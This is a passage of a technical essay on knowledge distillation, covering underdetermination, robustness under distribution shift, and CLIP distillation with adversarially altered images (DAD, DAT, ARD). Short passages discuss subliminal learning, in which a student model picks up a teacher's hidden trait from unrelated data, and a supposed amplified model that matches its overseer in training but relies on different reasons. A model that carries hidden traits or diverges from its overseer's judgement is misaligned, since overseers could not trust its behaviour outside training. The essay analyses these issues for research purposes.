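A student that starts at (0.6, −0.2) therefore ends at (0.9, 0.1) and outputs 0.8t on (t, −t), which is close to the teacher. One that starts at (0, 1) never moves, because it already fits every transfer input. So the student's output on uncovered inputs depends on its starting weights. Real networks aren't linear, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. But they start from random weights, and two students that differ only in their seed could behave differently outside the transfer set for the same reason.

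The student also learns more slowly when the transfer set contains few of the inputs that distinguish it from the teacher. Suppose 99% of the transfer inputs are (1, 1) and 1% are (1, 0). Gradient descent still ends at the teacher's weights, but it takes about 400 times as long to bring the student within 10% of the teacher on (1, −1) as on (1, 1). Stopping training when the ordinary error levelled off would leave the student with weights near (0.5, 0.5). A similar delay may explain why Ponnock's students became robust so late in training, although Ponnock did not test this.

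### What agreement does guarantee

Agreement on ordinary images does limit the student's error under shift, but the limit is often too loose to be useful. The student can be wrong about an image only if the teacher is also wrong or the two disagree. Therefore

student error under shift ≤ teacher error under shift + disagreement under shift

Let p(x) be the probability density of image x among ordinary images and q(x) its density among shifted ones. If M is the largest value that q(x)/p(x) takes for any image, then

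disagreement under shift ≤ M × ordinary disagreement

If M = 2, for example, no kind of image is more than twice as common among the shifted images as among the ordinary ones, so the rate of disagreement can at most double.

Zhou and colleagues' CLIP teacher misclassified 12.3% of ImageNet-R. Suppose a student disagrees with it on 5% of ordinary images. If M were 2, they would disagree on at most 10% of ImageNet-R images, and the student's error there would be at most 22.3%. If M were 20, the limit would be 112.3%, which is no constraint because error can't exceed 100%.

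Real shifts can easily have a much larger M. Suppose that one ordinary image in 1,000 is a drawing, and that the shifted test set consists entirely of drawings of the same kind. M is then 1,000. A student could agree with its teacher on 99.9% of ordinary images and disagree on every drawing. If the ordinary images include no drawings at all, M is infinite and the bound is empty. The linear example is a case of this, since (t, −t) never occurs in its transfer set. (Zhou and colleagues' own theoretical argument uses the Wasserstein distance, which can stay finite when two distributions don't overlap.)

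The bound describes the worst case, so a student may do far better than it guarantees. The first inequality can also be rearranged to give a minimum for the disagreement. Zhou and colleagues' distilled ResNet-50 misclassified 53.0% of ImageNet-R and its teacher misclassified 12.3%, so the two must have disagreed on at least 53.0 − 12.3 = 40.7% of those images.

### Three causes and how to tell them apart

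A student may disagree with its teacher because the transfer set lacks the relevant inputs, because the student is too small to represent what the teacher does, or because training failed to find weights that would have matched the teacher. Identifying the cause is useful because the remedies differ.

| Cause | What it looks like in the linear example | Test that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing coverage | The student fits every (t, t) and fails on (t, −t) | Keep the student and the training recipe fixed, add inputs from the missing region, and measure agreement on fresh inputs from there |
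| Student too small | A student that must keep w₁ = w₂ can't fit both (1, 1) and (1, 0), even with both in the transfer set | Keep the inputs fixed and enlarge the student, up to the teacher's own architecture |
| Failed optimisation | Training stops at (0.3, 0.3), so the student doesn't even fit (t, t) | Give the student the teacher's architecture and measure agreement on the transfer set itself |

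In self-distillation, the student has the same architecture as the teacher, so it could match the teacher by using the same weights. If it still disagrees with the teacher on the transfer set, neither its size nor the set's coverage can explain the disagreement.

Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, ran all three kinds of test. They measured fidelity mainly by top-1 agreement, the share of images for which student and teacher choose the same class. Two accurate models often agree because both are right, so as a control they compared each student with another student distilled in the same way from a different teacher. In their main experiments, they also left the true labels out of the loss so the student learned only from the teacher.

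On an easy task, distillation produced a student that closely matched its teacher. The teacher was LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, trained on only 200 MNIST digits to an accuracy of 84% to 86%. The student had the same architecture and was distilled on the 60,000 MNIST training digits and up to 697,932 more images from EMNIST, a larger set of handwritten characters. With enough of these images, the student agreed with the teacher on over 99% of test digits, including many that the teacher got wrong.

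### When more inputs help less than expected

The same approach worked much less well on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Teacher and student were both ResNet-56s. Stanton and colleagues enlarged the transfer set with synthetic images from a GAN (generative adversarial network) trained to produce images resembling CIFAR-100's. Agreement on test images rose as they added more synthetic images, but stayed below 80% even with the largest set.

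The student's accuracy fell as its fidelity to the teacher rose. With few transfer images, it was more accurate than its teacher, which was possible only because it didn't copy the teacher exactly, and it lost that advantage as it copied more closely. When the teacher was instead an ensemble of three networks, whose combined predictions are more accurate than a single network's, fidelity and accuracy rose together, though accuracy rose only slightly. CLIP's students are closer to this second case, since their teacher is far better than they are on shifted images.

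Size explained little of the disagreement. The identical student had all the capacity it needed, and doubling the depth of a student taught by an ensemble raised agreement by only 2 or 3 points. Students also disagreed with their teachers on the larger photographs in ImageNet, where a ResNet-50 student agreed with a ResNet-50 teacher on 85.5% of test images, and with an ensemble of five on 88.4%. Disagreement was therefore 12% to 15% on ordinary photographs, far less than the 40.7% minimum for Zhou and colleagues' student on renditions. The comparison is rough because the teachers were different, but it gives some idea of how much disagreement can grow under shift.

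Stanton and colleagues tested coverage by varying the transfer images for a student distilled from five ResNet-56 networks. With only flips and crops, at a temperature of 4, the student agreed with its teacher on 84.5% of test images. Mixup, which blends pairs of images, was the best alternative and reached 86%. Random noise and photographs of house numbers lowered both accuracy and agreement. Students distilled from an unrelated teacher often agreed with the original teacher nearly as much as its own students did, which means that much of the agreement did not come from copying.

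They also tested whether the teacher's own training images make a poor transfer set, since the teacher has already fitted them. They split CIFAR-100's training images in half, trained teachers on one half, and distilled students on either half or on both. Students distilled on the half the teacher hadn't seen had higher fidelity to the teacher, while those distilled on the teacher's own half were more accurate. But the best agreement between student and teacher was again only about 85%.

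The students often failed to match their teachers even on the transfer set. With 50,000 GAN images, a ResNet-56 student agreed with a teacher of the same architecture on 95% of the images it had trained on. With rotations, vertical flips and colour changes combined, agreement fell to 60%. The extra inputs gave the student more information about the teacher's behaviour but made that behaviour harder to match.

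Stanton and colleagues then looked for changes that would make training succeed. They used two identical ResNet-20 networks and replaced a normalisation layer that can make networks with equal weights give different outputs. The student agreed with the teacher on 79.0% of its training images after 300 epochs and 83.3% after 5,000. Changing the optimiser to Adam lowered agreement. Training succeeded when they started the student close enough to the finished teacher, by setting its initial weights to a mixture of the teacher's final weights and random ones. Training still ended in a poor solution when the teacher's share of the mixture was a quarter or less, but agreement jumped to nearly 100% when it was 37.5%.

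This trick doesn't work for compression, because a small student can't start from a mixture of a large teacher's weights. A less demanding version, which started the student from the teacher's initial random weights, did not raise test agreement, which was 77.1% compared with 77.2% from an unrelated start.

Stanton and colleagues concluded that optimisation was the root cause, though they accepted that missing coverage, which they call an identifiability problem, can also contribute. Their evidence is strong for ordinary test images but weaker for robustness, because they tested only on images from the same source as the transfer set, which that set covers best. The conclusion might well be different for sketches or renditions.

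Coverage also matters somewhat more in the paper's own results than its conclusion suggests. With flips and crops, the student agreed with the teacher almost perfectly on the transfer set but on about 85% of test images. Failed optimisation can't fully explain that gap. It may still contribute, because agreement is easy on training images that the teacher nearly always classifies correctly, and the student may not have matched the teacher's exact probabilities. The combined augmentations had the lowest agreement during training but beat several other policies on test images, so showing the student more kinds of input helped even though it fitted them badly.

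### Students deviate in a consistent direction

An average over all images can't show whether a student's deviations from its teacher are random. *On student-teacher deviations in distillation* (Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues, 2023) therefore compares the probabilities that teacher and student give to the teacher's chosen class, example by example. In most of more than 20 settings, the student exaggerated the teacher's confidence. On images, the student was usually even less sure where the teacher was unsure, while on text it was more often even more confident where the teacher was confident. Both patterns also occurred in self-distillation, so the student's size can't be the whole explanation.

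Nagarajan and colleagues trace this to gradient descent, which learns fastest along the directions in which the training inputs vary most. In linear regression, a model trained for time t learns a fraction 1 − exp(−λt) of the target along each direction, where λ measures how much the inputs vary along it. The student learns only a fraction of what the teacher learned, so the two fractions multiply. If λ is 1 along one direction and 0.1 along another, and each model trains for t = 3, the teacher learns 95% of the target along the first direction and 26% along the second. The student learns 90% and 7%.

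They also observed the effect in small neural networks, and it can be useful. When they mislabelled part of CIFAR-100, the teacher gave the mislabelled images low confidence and the student gave them even less. A self-distilled ResNet-56 was about 3% more accurate than its teacher, which had the same architecture, because the student had fit less of the noise.

The same tendency could harm robustness. A feature that varies little among photographs may be what distinguishes one drawing from another, and distillation would teach the student to rely on it even less. This is an extrapolation, since Nagarajan and colleagues studied teachers trained on the same data as their students and did not test under distribution shift. CLIP learned from much more varied data, so it may not share those teachers' bias, but its student still learns by gradient descent on photographs.

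Their work also suggests a reason to keep the true labels in the loss. Distillation can hurt the student when the teacher misclassifies many of the training images. Switching to the labels partway through training helps in that case, but hurts when the teacher classifies all the images correctly. A zero-shot CLIP model with about 76% accuracy on ImageNet seems closer to the first case.

### How the amount of data changes the picture

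Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) found that how much a student needs high fidelity to be accurate depends on how much data it has, whereas Stanton and colleagues' results made high fidelity look almost unnecessary. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, the 2025 paper, gave students various fractions of the teacher's training set and compared distillation with ordinary training on labels, using the same architecture for both. The results on CIFAR-100 were as follows.

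| Share of the teacher's training set | Accuracy with labels (%) | Gain from distillation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12.4 | 9.8 |
| 10% | 35.4 | 25.5 |
| 20% | 53.2 | 16.7 |
| 40% | 65.7 | 8.8 |
| 100% | 74.4 | 2.1 |

Label smoothing, which spreads a little probability evenly over the wrong classes, gained only about half a point at every size. The benefit must therefore come from the specific probabilities the teacher assigns to each class, not just from their being soft.

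Lanzillotta and colleagues found that students that gained more from distillation also agreed more with their teacher. They measured the increase in agreement over a student trained on labels with the same data, which removes much of the agreement that any accurate model would show. They propose revising Stanton and colleagues' conclusion to say that most of the improvement accompanies closer agreement, although perfect agreement is neither necessary nor achieved in practice. The two studies are compatible because Stanton and colleagues mostly used full-sized transfer sets, where there is little left to gain from distillation.

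Students trained on small fractions of CIFAR-10 from three different random initialisations also had much more similar internal features when they were distilled than when they were trained on labels. So the teacher's outputs reduce underdetermination, at least as measured on ordinary images.

ImageNet has about 0.3% as many images as CLIP's training set, but that may not mean a CLIP student will benefit greatly. Lanzillotta and colleagues' main experiments drew the student's images from the same source as the teacher's, and the fractions in the CIFAR-100 table go down only to 2%. A random 10% of a dataset still contains examples of most things in it. ImageNet is more like a slice of CLIP's data with most of the drawings removed, so it loses coverage as well as quantity.

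### A teacher built to fail outside its domain

CLIP's students do somewhat better under shift than other ImageNet models, but it is hard to tell how much of this they learned from CLIP and how much they would have learned anyway. The two are easier to separate when the teacher behaves absurdly outside its domain. *When Data-Free Knowledge Distillation Meets Non-Transferable Teacher* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) distils teachers trained to behave this way. Model owners can use such training to stop others from applying a model outside its intended domain.

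The teacher was a ResNet-34 with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, as its intended domain. The outside domain was STL, a collection of photographs from another source with the same classes. The training loss was

L = L_id − min(1, α · L_out · L_feat)

Here L_id is the standard classification loss on CIFAR-10, L_out and L_feat measure how far the teacher's outputs and internal features on STL differ from those on CIFAR-10, and α is a weight. The second term is subtracted, so training increases these differences until the term reaches its cap of 1. A teacher trained this way typically puts all the STL images into a single class.

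Hong and colleagues' main subject is distillation without real data, but an appendix reports ordinary distillation into a ResNet-18 with three different transfer sets.

| Model | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) | Accuracy on STL (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 90.8 | 10.4 |
| Student distilled on CIFAR-10 only | 80.4 | 58.1 |
| Student distilled on STL only | 10.6 | 10.4 |
| Student distilled on both | 76.6 | 10.5 |

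The teacher performed at chance on STL, but the student distilled only on CIFAR-10 images classified most STL images correctly. Their accuracies imply that the two agreed on at least 71% of CIFAR-10's test images and disagreed on at least 47% of STL's. When the transfer set included STL images, the student reproduced the teacher's failure almost exactly. The student's behaviour on STL thus depended on whether it had been trained on the teacher's outputs for STL images.

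A second test used images of digits, which belong to none of CIFAR-10's classes. The teacher assigned all of them to one designated class. A student distilled with digits in its transfer set did the same, while one distilled on CIFAR-10 alone assigned 30.0% of them to that class. This is three times what an even spread over ten classes would give, so a little of the teacher's behaviour may have transferred. But a student that has never seen a digit must still assign it to some class, and without a comparison student distilled from an ordinary teacher, the figure is hard to interpret. The STL result lacks this comparison too. An ordinary teacher's student might have scored above 58.1%, in which case some of the damage did transfer.

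Hong and colleagues' teacher was trained to handle CIFAR-10 and STL as separately as possible, so its answers on CIFAR-10 gave little hint of its failure on STL. This shows that a teacher's behaviour on unseen inputs need not transfer to the student. But nobody trained CLIP to keep drawings and photographs apart, so its responses to photographs may reveal more about how it handles drawings. If it recognises a banana by the same features in both, its probabilities for photographs will reflect those features, and a student may pick some of them up. The distilled ResNet-50's partial gain on ImageNet-R is consistent with this. How much behaviour transfers depends on how closely the teacher's responses to seen and unseen inputs are connected.

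### An exception in language models

In language models, a student can pick up a teacher's behaviour from seemingly unrelated data. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the procedure. Researchers give a teacher some trait, for example by instructing it to love cats, then have it answer unrelated requests, such as continuing a sequence of numbers. They fine-tune a student on the answers. When asked about animals, the student may show the same preference, even though its transfer set never mentioned cats.

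The linear example suggests how this could happen. Training moves the student's weights towards the teacher's along every direction the data cover, and in a large network the same weights affect responses to many kinds of input. Training the student to match the teacher on number sequences can therefore change the student's answers about animals, provided the two networks use their weights in similar ways.

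Researchers disagree about how similar the teacher and student networks have to be. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that they must start from the same weights, because otherwise the student lacks the internal structures that link the teacher's trait to small irregularities in its answers. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) varied the starting weights, training data, model size and architecture, and found that teacher and student need not share any of them. This direct test is stronger evidence than a theoretical argument, though the effect still appears most consistently when teacher and student derive from the same model.

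Whether the subliminal effect requires teacher and student to start from the same weights matters for CLIP, because its small students nearly always have a different architecture and separately initialised weights. If it does, these students cannot gain robustness through the effect. Otherwise, they might pick up a little robustness even from photographs that contain no obvious trace of it. However, a preference for cats is a single simple tendency, whereas recognising sketches of 1,000 classes requires many specific features. The subliminal effect is also hard to reconcile with Stanton and colleagues' image classifiers, which agreed with their teacher no more often when they started from the same weights.

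### Many good models, different behaviour

Underdetermination also occurs outside distillation. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. They found that such models can behave very differently once deployed, although engineers often treat them as interchangeable. The paper's examples come from computer vision, medical imaging, language processing, clinical risk prediction and genomics.

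They distinguish this from the more familiar case in which a model learns a pattern from the training data that doesn't hold in deployment. There, the best model for the training domain is the wrong one for the new domain. With underspecification, a model that is good in both domains may be among the candidates, but nothing in the training data or the usual test identifies it. In the linear example, the weights (1, 0) were available, but nothing in the transfer set led gradient descent to them rather than to (0.5, 0.5).

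Soft labels should rule out many students that hard labels would allow, but they do not directly constrain a student's outputs on images outside the transfer set. If shape and texture always indicate the same class in that set, even the teacher's exact probabilities may not show which one it relied on.

Standard ImageNet models lie close to the line that Taori and colleagues fitted, so they evidently behave in similar ways where their training data doesn't determine the answer. This gives some reason to doubt that underspecification is severe in this field, but it offers little reassurance to someone distilling CLIP. If the usual architectures and optimisers steer ImageNet-trained networks towards similar behaviour under shift, they will tend to steer a student the same way wherever CLIP's outputs don't determine its behaviour. There are also exceptions to the pattern, such as Wortsman and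 colleagues' fine-tuned CLIP models, which performed similarly on ImageNet but not under shift.

Some proposals for making advanced AI systems safe depend on similar copying. In iterated amplification, proposed by Paul Christiano, a human overseer answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones and giving those to copies of the current model. Developers then train a new model to imitate the answers that the human and the copies produce together, and repeat the process with the new model as the assistant. Each model is meant to inherit the judgement of an overseer that people have reason to trust. But many different models could match the overseer's answers to the training questions equally well. One might share the overseer's reasons, while another might rely on something that merely went along with them in training, as x₂ went along with x₁. Their answers would differ only on questions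 unlike the training questions, so developers would need to find such questions and either add them to the training or test the model on them before relying on it.

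## Does it help to distil on adversarially altered images?

If a student misclassifies drawings because its transfer set has none, adding different inputs should help. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues did this without collecting new pictures by altering ImageNet's photographs to lower CLIP's confidence in classifying them. They then trained the student on CLIP's outputs for both the original and altered photographs, a method they call discrete adversarial distillation (DAD). A ViT-B student trained with DAD classified 65.1% of the renditions in ImageNet-R correctly, compared with 51.5% after plain distillation. DAD closed 53% of the student's gap to its teacher, while plain distillation closed 25%.

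### Altering a photograph without spoiling it

DAD builds on adversarial training, which teaches a model to classify images altered to mislead it. In symbols, it looks for the weights θ that solve

min_θ E [ max_δ L(x + δ, y; θ) ], with δ no larger than ε

Here x is an image, y its label, δ the change made to its pixels and L the classification loss. The inner step finds the change that increases the loss most, usually by following the gradient of the loss, and the outer step adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered image.

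Changing individual pixels this way tends to lower accuracy on ordinary images. *Enhance the Visual Representation via Discrete Adversarial Training* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) compared a normal ResNet-50 with versions adversarially trained at various strengths. When each pixel could change by up to 1/255 of its range, accuracy rose from 36.2% to 40.1% on ImageNet-R but fell from 76.1% to 72.1% on ImageNet. At 8/255, accuracy was lower than the normal model's on both, at 34.4% on ImageNet-R and 54.5% on ImageNet.

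Their alternative, discrete adversarial training (DAT), passes the altered image through a VQGAN, a network that compresses and reconstructs images. Its encoder turns each small square of the image into a short list of numbers. The VQGAN replaces each list with the nearest entry in a codebook, a table of lists learned beforehand, and a decoder turns the chosen entries back into an image. Mao and colleagues call the entries visual words. Their main codebook has 16,384 of them, each made up of four numbers. Each word represents a square eight pixels wide, so a 224-by-224-pixel image becomes 784 words.

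The codebook acts like rounding. Suppose it held only the numbers 0 and 1, and the encoder gave a square the value 0.4. The VQGAN would replace this with 0. A change to 0.45 would still round to 0 and disappear from the rebuilt picture, while a change to 0.6 would switch the square to 1. An adversarial change therefore either disappears or swaps one part found in real pictures for another.

Rounding has no useful gradient, so DAT approximates one. It rebuilds the original image, calculates the gradient of the loss at the rebuilt version, and applies it to the original as if the two were identical. This avoids backpropagating through the whole VQGAN, which would more than triple the memory and computation.

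At DAT's usual strength, only 3.8% of the visual words change, or about 30 of the 784. The altered images also stay close to real photographs by the Fréchet inception distance, which is lower when two sets of images have more similar statistics. The distance was 14.65 for DAT's images and 65.18 for images with altered pixels.

### From adversarial training to distillation

DAT alters images to mislead the model it is training, whereas DAD alters them to mislead the teacher.

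1. Find the small change that raises CLIP's loss on the photograph's true label.
2. Add the change and rebuild the result with the VQGAN.
3. Keep the rebuilt image only if CLIP still assigns it to the correct class.
4. Store it, so that later passes through the training set can reuse it.
5. Train the student to match CLIP on the photograph and on the rebuilt image.

The third step makes the images hard for CLIP, but not so hard that it misclassifies them. It also means DAD needs labels. If CLIP misclassifies about a quarter of the training photographs, as it does on ImageNet's validation images, roughly that share will have no altered version. The classes that CLIP misclassifies most often will get the fewest extra images.

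Leaving aside the weights that balance the terms, the student's loss is

L = CE(y, student(x)) + KL(teacher(x) ‖ student(x)) + KL(teacher(x′) ‖ student(x′))

where x′ is the rebuilt image. The first two terms are plain distillation, and only the third is new. It contains no cross-entropy with the label because the alteration may have removed some of the evidence for that label. Suppose CLIP gives a photograph of a BMW a 98% probability of being a BMW, and gives the rebuilt version 60%, with most of the rest on other cars. The hard label would demand full confidence in both cases. CLIP's probabilities tell the student that the second picture is more ambiguous and which classes it now resembles.

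The images can be stored because the teacher is frozen, so an image that is hard for it in the first epoch is just as hard in the last. The model that DAT targets changes with every training step, so DAT has to make new images each time.

| Training method | Cost relative to ordinary training |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1× |
| DAD | 2× |
| DAT, with one gradient step per image | 3.5× |
| Adversarial training, with ten gradient steps per image | 11× |

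Each gradient step takes about as much compute as an ordinary training step, which accounts for the factor of 11. DAD's factor of two is about what we would expect, since the student sees two versions of every photograph. None of these figures includes the compute used to train CLIP.

### What the students gained

The table compares ViT-B/16 models, whose patches are 16 pixels wide. Pyramid adversarial training, a method from 2021, alters images at several scales at once, from single pixels to large blocks.

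| Training of the ViT-B/16 | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-V2 (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) | ImageNet-A (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard augmentation | 79.9 | 67.9 | 39.5 | 29.2 | 19.0 |
| Pyramid adversarial training | 81.7 | 70.3 | 47.3 | 36.9 | 23.2 |
| DAT | 81.5 | 70.8 | 47.3 | 34.8 | 30.2 |
| DAD with CLIP | 79.6 | 69.9 | 65.1 | 46.1 | 31.8 |

DAD's advantage over DAT is largest on the test sets where CLIP is most unusual. DAD leads by about 18 points on renditions and 11 on sketches, but by less than two on ImageNet-A, and it trails DAT on ImageNet and ImageNet-V2. Averages over the five test sets (58.5% for DAD and 52.9% for DAT) hide this pattern. One table in Zhou and colleagues' appendix gives DAD's average as 69.5%, but the scores in that row also average 58.5%.

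DAD raised this student's accuracy on ImageNet-R by 25.6 points but left its ImageNet accuracy almost unchanged. Nearly all of the gain is therefore what Taori and colleagues call effective robustness, meaning improvement beyond what higher ImageNet accuracy would predict. DAT and pyramid training did raise ImageNet accuracy, so we would expect a small part of their gains from that alone.

The scores for the undistilled ViT-B match those Mao and colleagues published a year earlier, so Zhou and colleagues may have reused them instead of retraining the model. Mao and colleagues added DAT to their baseline without changing any other setting, so their own comparison isolates the effect of DAT. If the DAD student followed a different training recipe, some of its lead could come from that. A different recipe seems very unlikely to add 18 points on renditions while taking two away on ordinary photographs,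 but it could matter for the smaller differences on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-V2.

For a ResNet-50, DAT raised accuracy on ImageNet-R from 36.2% to 41.9%, and pyramid training raised it to 38.9%. Plain distillation from CLIP brought a ResNet-50 to 47.0%. Training on CLIP's probabilities for ordinary photographs therefore helped more on renditions than training on altered images with ordinary labels, and the same is true of the ViT-B.

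The ranking is different for synthetic shifts. DAT lowered the ViT-B's mean corruption error on ImageNet-C from 54.5 to 44.7, and pyramid training lowered it to 45.0, but plain distillation from CLIP raised it. DAT also raised accuracy on Stylized-ImageNet from 16.6% to 23.1%. DAD's student inherits some of CLIP's weakness on synthetic shifts, so there is less reason to prefer it for noisy or blurred images.

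Even DAT does not help with every corruption. It made the ResNet-50 better at recognising noisy images but worse at recognising foggy or low-contrast ones. The ViT-B improved on all 15 types of corruption, and Mao and colleagues suspect that transformers are better suited to training on discrete images.

### Which ingredient does the work?

DAD changes both the images and the targets. Zhou and colleagues tested each change separately with the ViT-B, and the two matter about equally on ImageNet-R.

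| | Ordinary photographs only | With altered images |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 39.5% | 51.7% |
| CLIP's probabilities | 51.5% | 65.1% |

The altered images alone added 12.2 points, and distillation alone added 12.0. Together they added 25.6, which is 1.4 more than the sum. An excess this small could easily be chance, because different random seeds might shift any of the four scores. The safe conclusion is that the gains are roughly additive, so neither method merely duplicates the other.

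On ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A, the combined gain was again larger than the sum of the separate gains. On ImageNet-A, plain distillation had lowered the student's accuracy by three points, but the full method raised it by nearly 13. Distilling CLIP's probabilities evidently did not reduce accuracy on these photographs when the student was also trained on CLIP's probabilities for altered images.

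CLIP still influenced the 51.7% score for altered images with labels, even though the student never saw CLIP's probabilities. CLIP's gradients shaped the images, and its predictions determined which ones were kept. DAT, which also trains on rebuilt adversarial images with labels, reached only 47.3%. The difference suggests but does not establish that images made to be difficult for CLIP are more useful than images made to be difficult for the student, because the two training procedures also differ in other ways. For example, DAT trains only on the altered images.

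Rebuilding the photographs does not explain the gain. Plain distillation on untouched photographs gave 51.5% accuracy on ImageNet-R. Accuracy was only 49.3% when Zhou and colleagues ran the photographs through the VQGAN without the gradient step, and 45.9% when they used Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image generator, with the same generic prompt for every photograph. So making the transfer set more varied is not enough, and the direction of the change seems to matter a great deal.

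DAT depended less on the direction. As a control, Mao and colleagues replaced 3.8% of the visual words at random, the same share that the adversarial version changes.

| ResNet-50 trained on | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 36.2 | 24.1 |
| Rebuilt photographs, no changes | 38.4 | 24.6 |
| Rebuilt photographs, random changes | 40.2 | 26.2 |
| Rebuilt photographs, adversarial changes | 41.9 | 27.3 |

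Random changes produced about 70% of DAT's gain on renditions and 65% of its gain on sketches. Running the same control with CLIP as the teacher would show how much of the 15.8-point difference between 49.3% and 65.1% comes from following CLIP's gradient and how much comes from changing any words at all.

Larger changes made DAT worse. At four times the usual strength, when 13% of the words changed, the ResNet-50's accuracy fell back to 38.8% on ImageNet-R and to 74.3% on ImageNet. Limiting how much each pixel could change before the VQGAN rebuilt the image didn't help either. ImageNet-R accuracy was 39.1% with a tight limit of 1/255 and 41.7% with a looser limit of 4/255, about the same as with no limit. The codebook seems to keep the images realistic without a limit. The student doesn't need the VQGAN after training, and when Mao and colleagues kept it at test time, the ResNet-50's ImageNet-R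 accuracy dropped by about two points.

### Does the theory explain the gain?

Zhou and colleagues give a theoretical argument for using the teacher to make the images. Their Lemmas 3.1 and 3.2 put an upper limit on the student's expected loss on shifted images. This limit grows with the Wasserstein distance between the training images and the shifted ones, which is the smallest average distance one would have to move the images of one distribution to turn it into the other. The lemmas therefore give a reason to bring the training images closer to those the student will be used on.

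However, an upper bound on the risk can grow with distance without the risk itself growing. The lemmas also fit the results rather poorly. The student gained almost 17 points on sketches, but if CLIP's gradients change about as few visual words as DAT's do, a rebuilt photograph of a banana is still a photograph and hardly any closer to a pencil sketch.

The claim that the teacher's examples are better than the student's relies on Lemma 3.4, which doesn't prove it because it only gives an upper bound on a difference between the two. A difference of at most 3, for example, could be 2 or −5, and these values rank the two kinds of example in opposite orders. To prove the claim, the lemma would have to establish the sign of the difference.

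The two-weight example used earlier to explain underdetermination offers a better reason. There the student's weights w₁ and w₂ both end at 0.5, because every transfer input has the form (t, t). The teacher's output is x₁ alone, so its gradient is (1, 0). Moving the input (1, 1) half a unit against this gradient gives (0.5, 1), where the teacher outputs 0.5. To match the teacher on both inputs, the student must satisfy

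w₁ + w₂ = 1 and 0.5w₁ + w₂ = 0.5

The only solution is w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, the teacher's own weights. One altered input has removed the ambiguity.

Altering the input along the student's own gradient does not help here. That gradient is (0.5, 0.5), so following it from (1, 1) leads to an input such as (0.75, 0.75), which still has the form (t, t) and gives the student no new information. The same holds for any linear student that starts from zero, because its weights stay within the span of the transfer inputs, and so does any change that follows its gradient. The teacher's gradient can have a component outside that span, and that component lies in exactly the direction the student is missing.

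This is an illustration, not a proof, because real networks have a different gradient at every image and the VQGAN distorts any change made along it. Still, it would account for two of the findings above. Altering photographs along CLIP's gradient changes the features that CLIP relies on and leaves others in place, so the student can learn which ones CLIP uses. If sketches share those features, the student could improve on sketches without training on any. Rebuilding the photographs without a gradient would not show the student which features CLIP uses.

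*Indirect Gradient Matching for Adversarial Robust Distillation* (2023) pursues a related idea more directly by training the student to match information about the teacher's gradients as well as its logits, though its aim is resistance to attacks.

### The target on the altered image

Distillation on adversarial images predates DAD. Goldblum and colleagues introduced ARD in *Adversarially Robust Distillation* (2019) to transfer adversarial robustness from a robust teacher to a student. ARD alters each image to mislead the student. It then trains the student, as *Faithful Knowledge Distillation* (2023) describes, to match the teacher's confidences on the original image. *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation* (2021) presents RSLAD, which keeps this design but drops the true labels and uses the robust teacher's soft labels in every loss term.

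| Method | Whom the altered image should mislead | Student's target on the altered image |
|---|---|---|
| DAT | The model in training | The true label |
| ARD and RSLAD | The student | The teacher's probabilities for the original image |
| DAD | The teacher | The teacher's probabilities for the altered image |

In the last two rows, ARD's target trains the student to ignore the change to the image, which is sensible when no person would notice it. DAD's target trains the student to respond to the change as the teacher does. In the two-weight example, suppose the student's target on (0.5, 1) were the teacher's output on the original input, which is 1. The student would then learn w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1 and rely entirely on the feature that the teacher ignores. ARD does not use the teacher's gradient in this way, so the example is not a fair test of it. But it shows that combining DAD's images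 with ARD's target can't be relied on to transfer the teacher's behaviour.

Changing the loss alone would not solve the problem either. *Knowledge Distillation from A Stronger Teacher* (2022) proposes DIST, which trains the student to preserve relations among the teacher's predictions instead of matching each probability exactly. This may make it easier to learn from a very strong teacher, but a looser match on the same photographs gives the student no further information about the teacher's predictions on other images.

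ARD works well on its own task, adversarial robustness. In Goldblum and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 teacher classified 44.5% of images correctly under a 20-step attack. A small MobileNetV2 reached 46.9% with adversarial training alone and 50.2% when distilled from that teacher with ARD, so the student was more robust than its teacher. A ResNet-18 student distilled from a teacher of the same architecture reached 51.2%.

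DAD does not make the student robust to adversarial attacks. The student fails against AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks, as DAD's design would lead us to expect. The training images are altered to attack the teacher, whereas an attacker would target the student. The VQGAN also removes many of the fine pixel patterns that attacks exploit, so the student rarely trains on them. In addition, CLIP had no adversarial training, and *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation* reports that soft labels from non-robust teachers do not improve a student's adversarial robustness.

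DAT does somewhat better in this respect because its images do target the model being trained. It raised the ResNet-50's accuracy under a simple one-step attack from 12.2% to 30.7%, and it helped against AutoAttack when each pixel could change by at most 1/255. That limit is very small, so DAT is not a strong defence either.

### Work since 2023

As of October 2026, no independent group appears to have replicated DAD on ImageNet, so its main results still come only from the original paper. Later studies do provide evidence about parts of the method.

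The nearest successor to DAD is *Improving Knowledge Distillation Under Unknown Covariate Shift Through Confidence-Guided Data Augmentation* (2025), which guides a diffusion model towards images on which teacher and student disagree. DAD alters images using only the teacher, so it may produce images on which the two already agree.

Distilling on altered images can make a student more robust without passing on the teacher's robustness, and which shifts benefit depends on the kind of alteration. *Beyond Dark Knowledge* (2026) distils several teachers into a MobileNetV2 on blended mixup images and tests the students on corrupted versions of CIFAR-100. They did better than a student trained on mixup alone when the corruption was smooth. They did worse on coarsely pixelated images, starting at the second of five severity levels with a ConvNeXt-Tiny teacher. The paper attributes both effects to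 the student's outputs changing more evenly between training images, a property the teacher does not have. DAD's concentrated gains on renditions and sketches seem more likely to have been learned from CLIP, but part of the 12.2-point gain from altered images alone could come from a similar change in the student's outputs.

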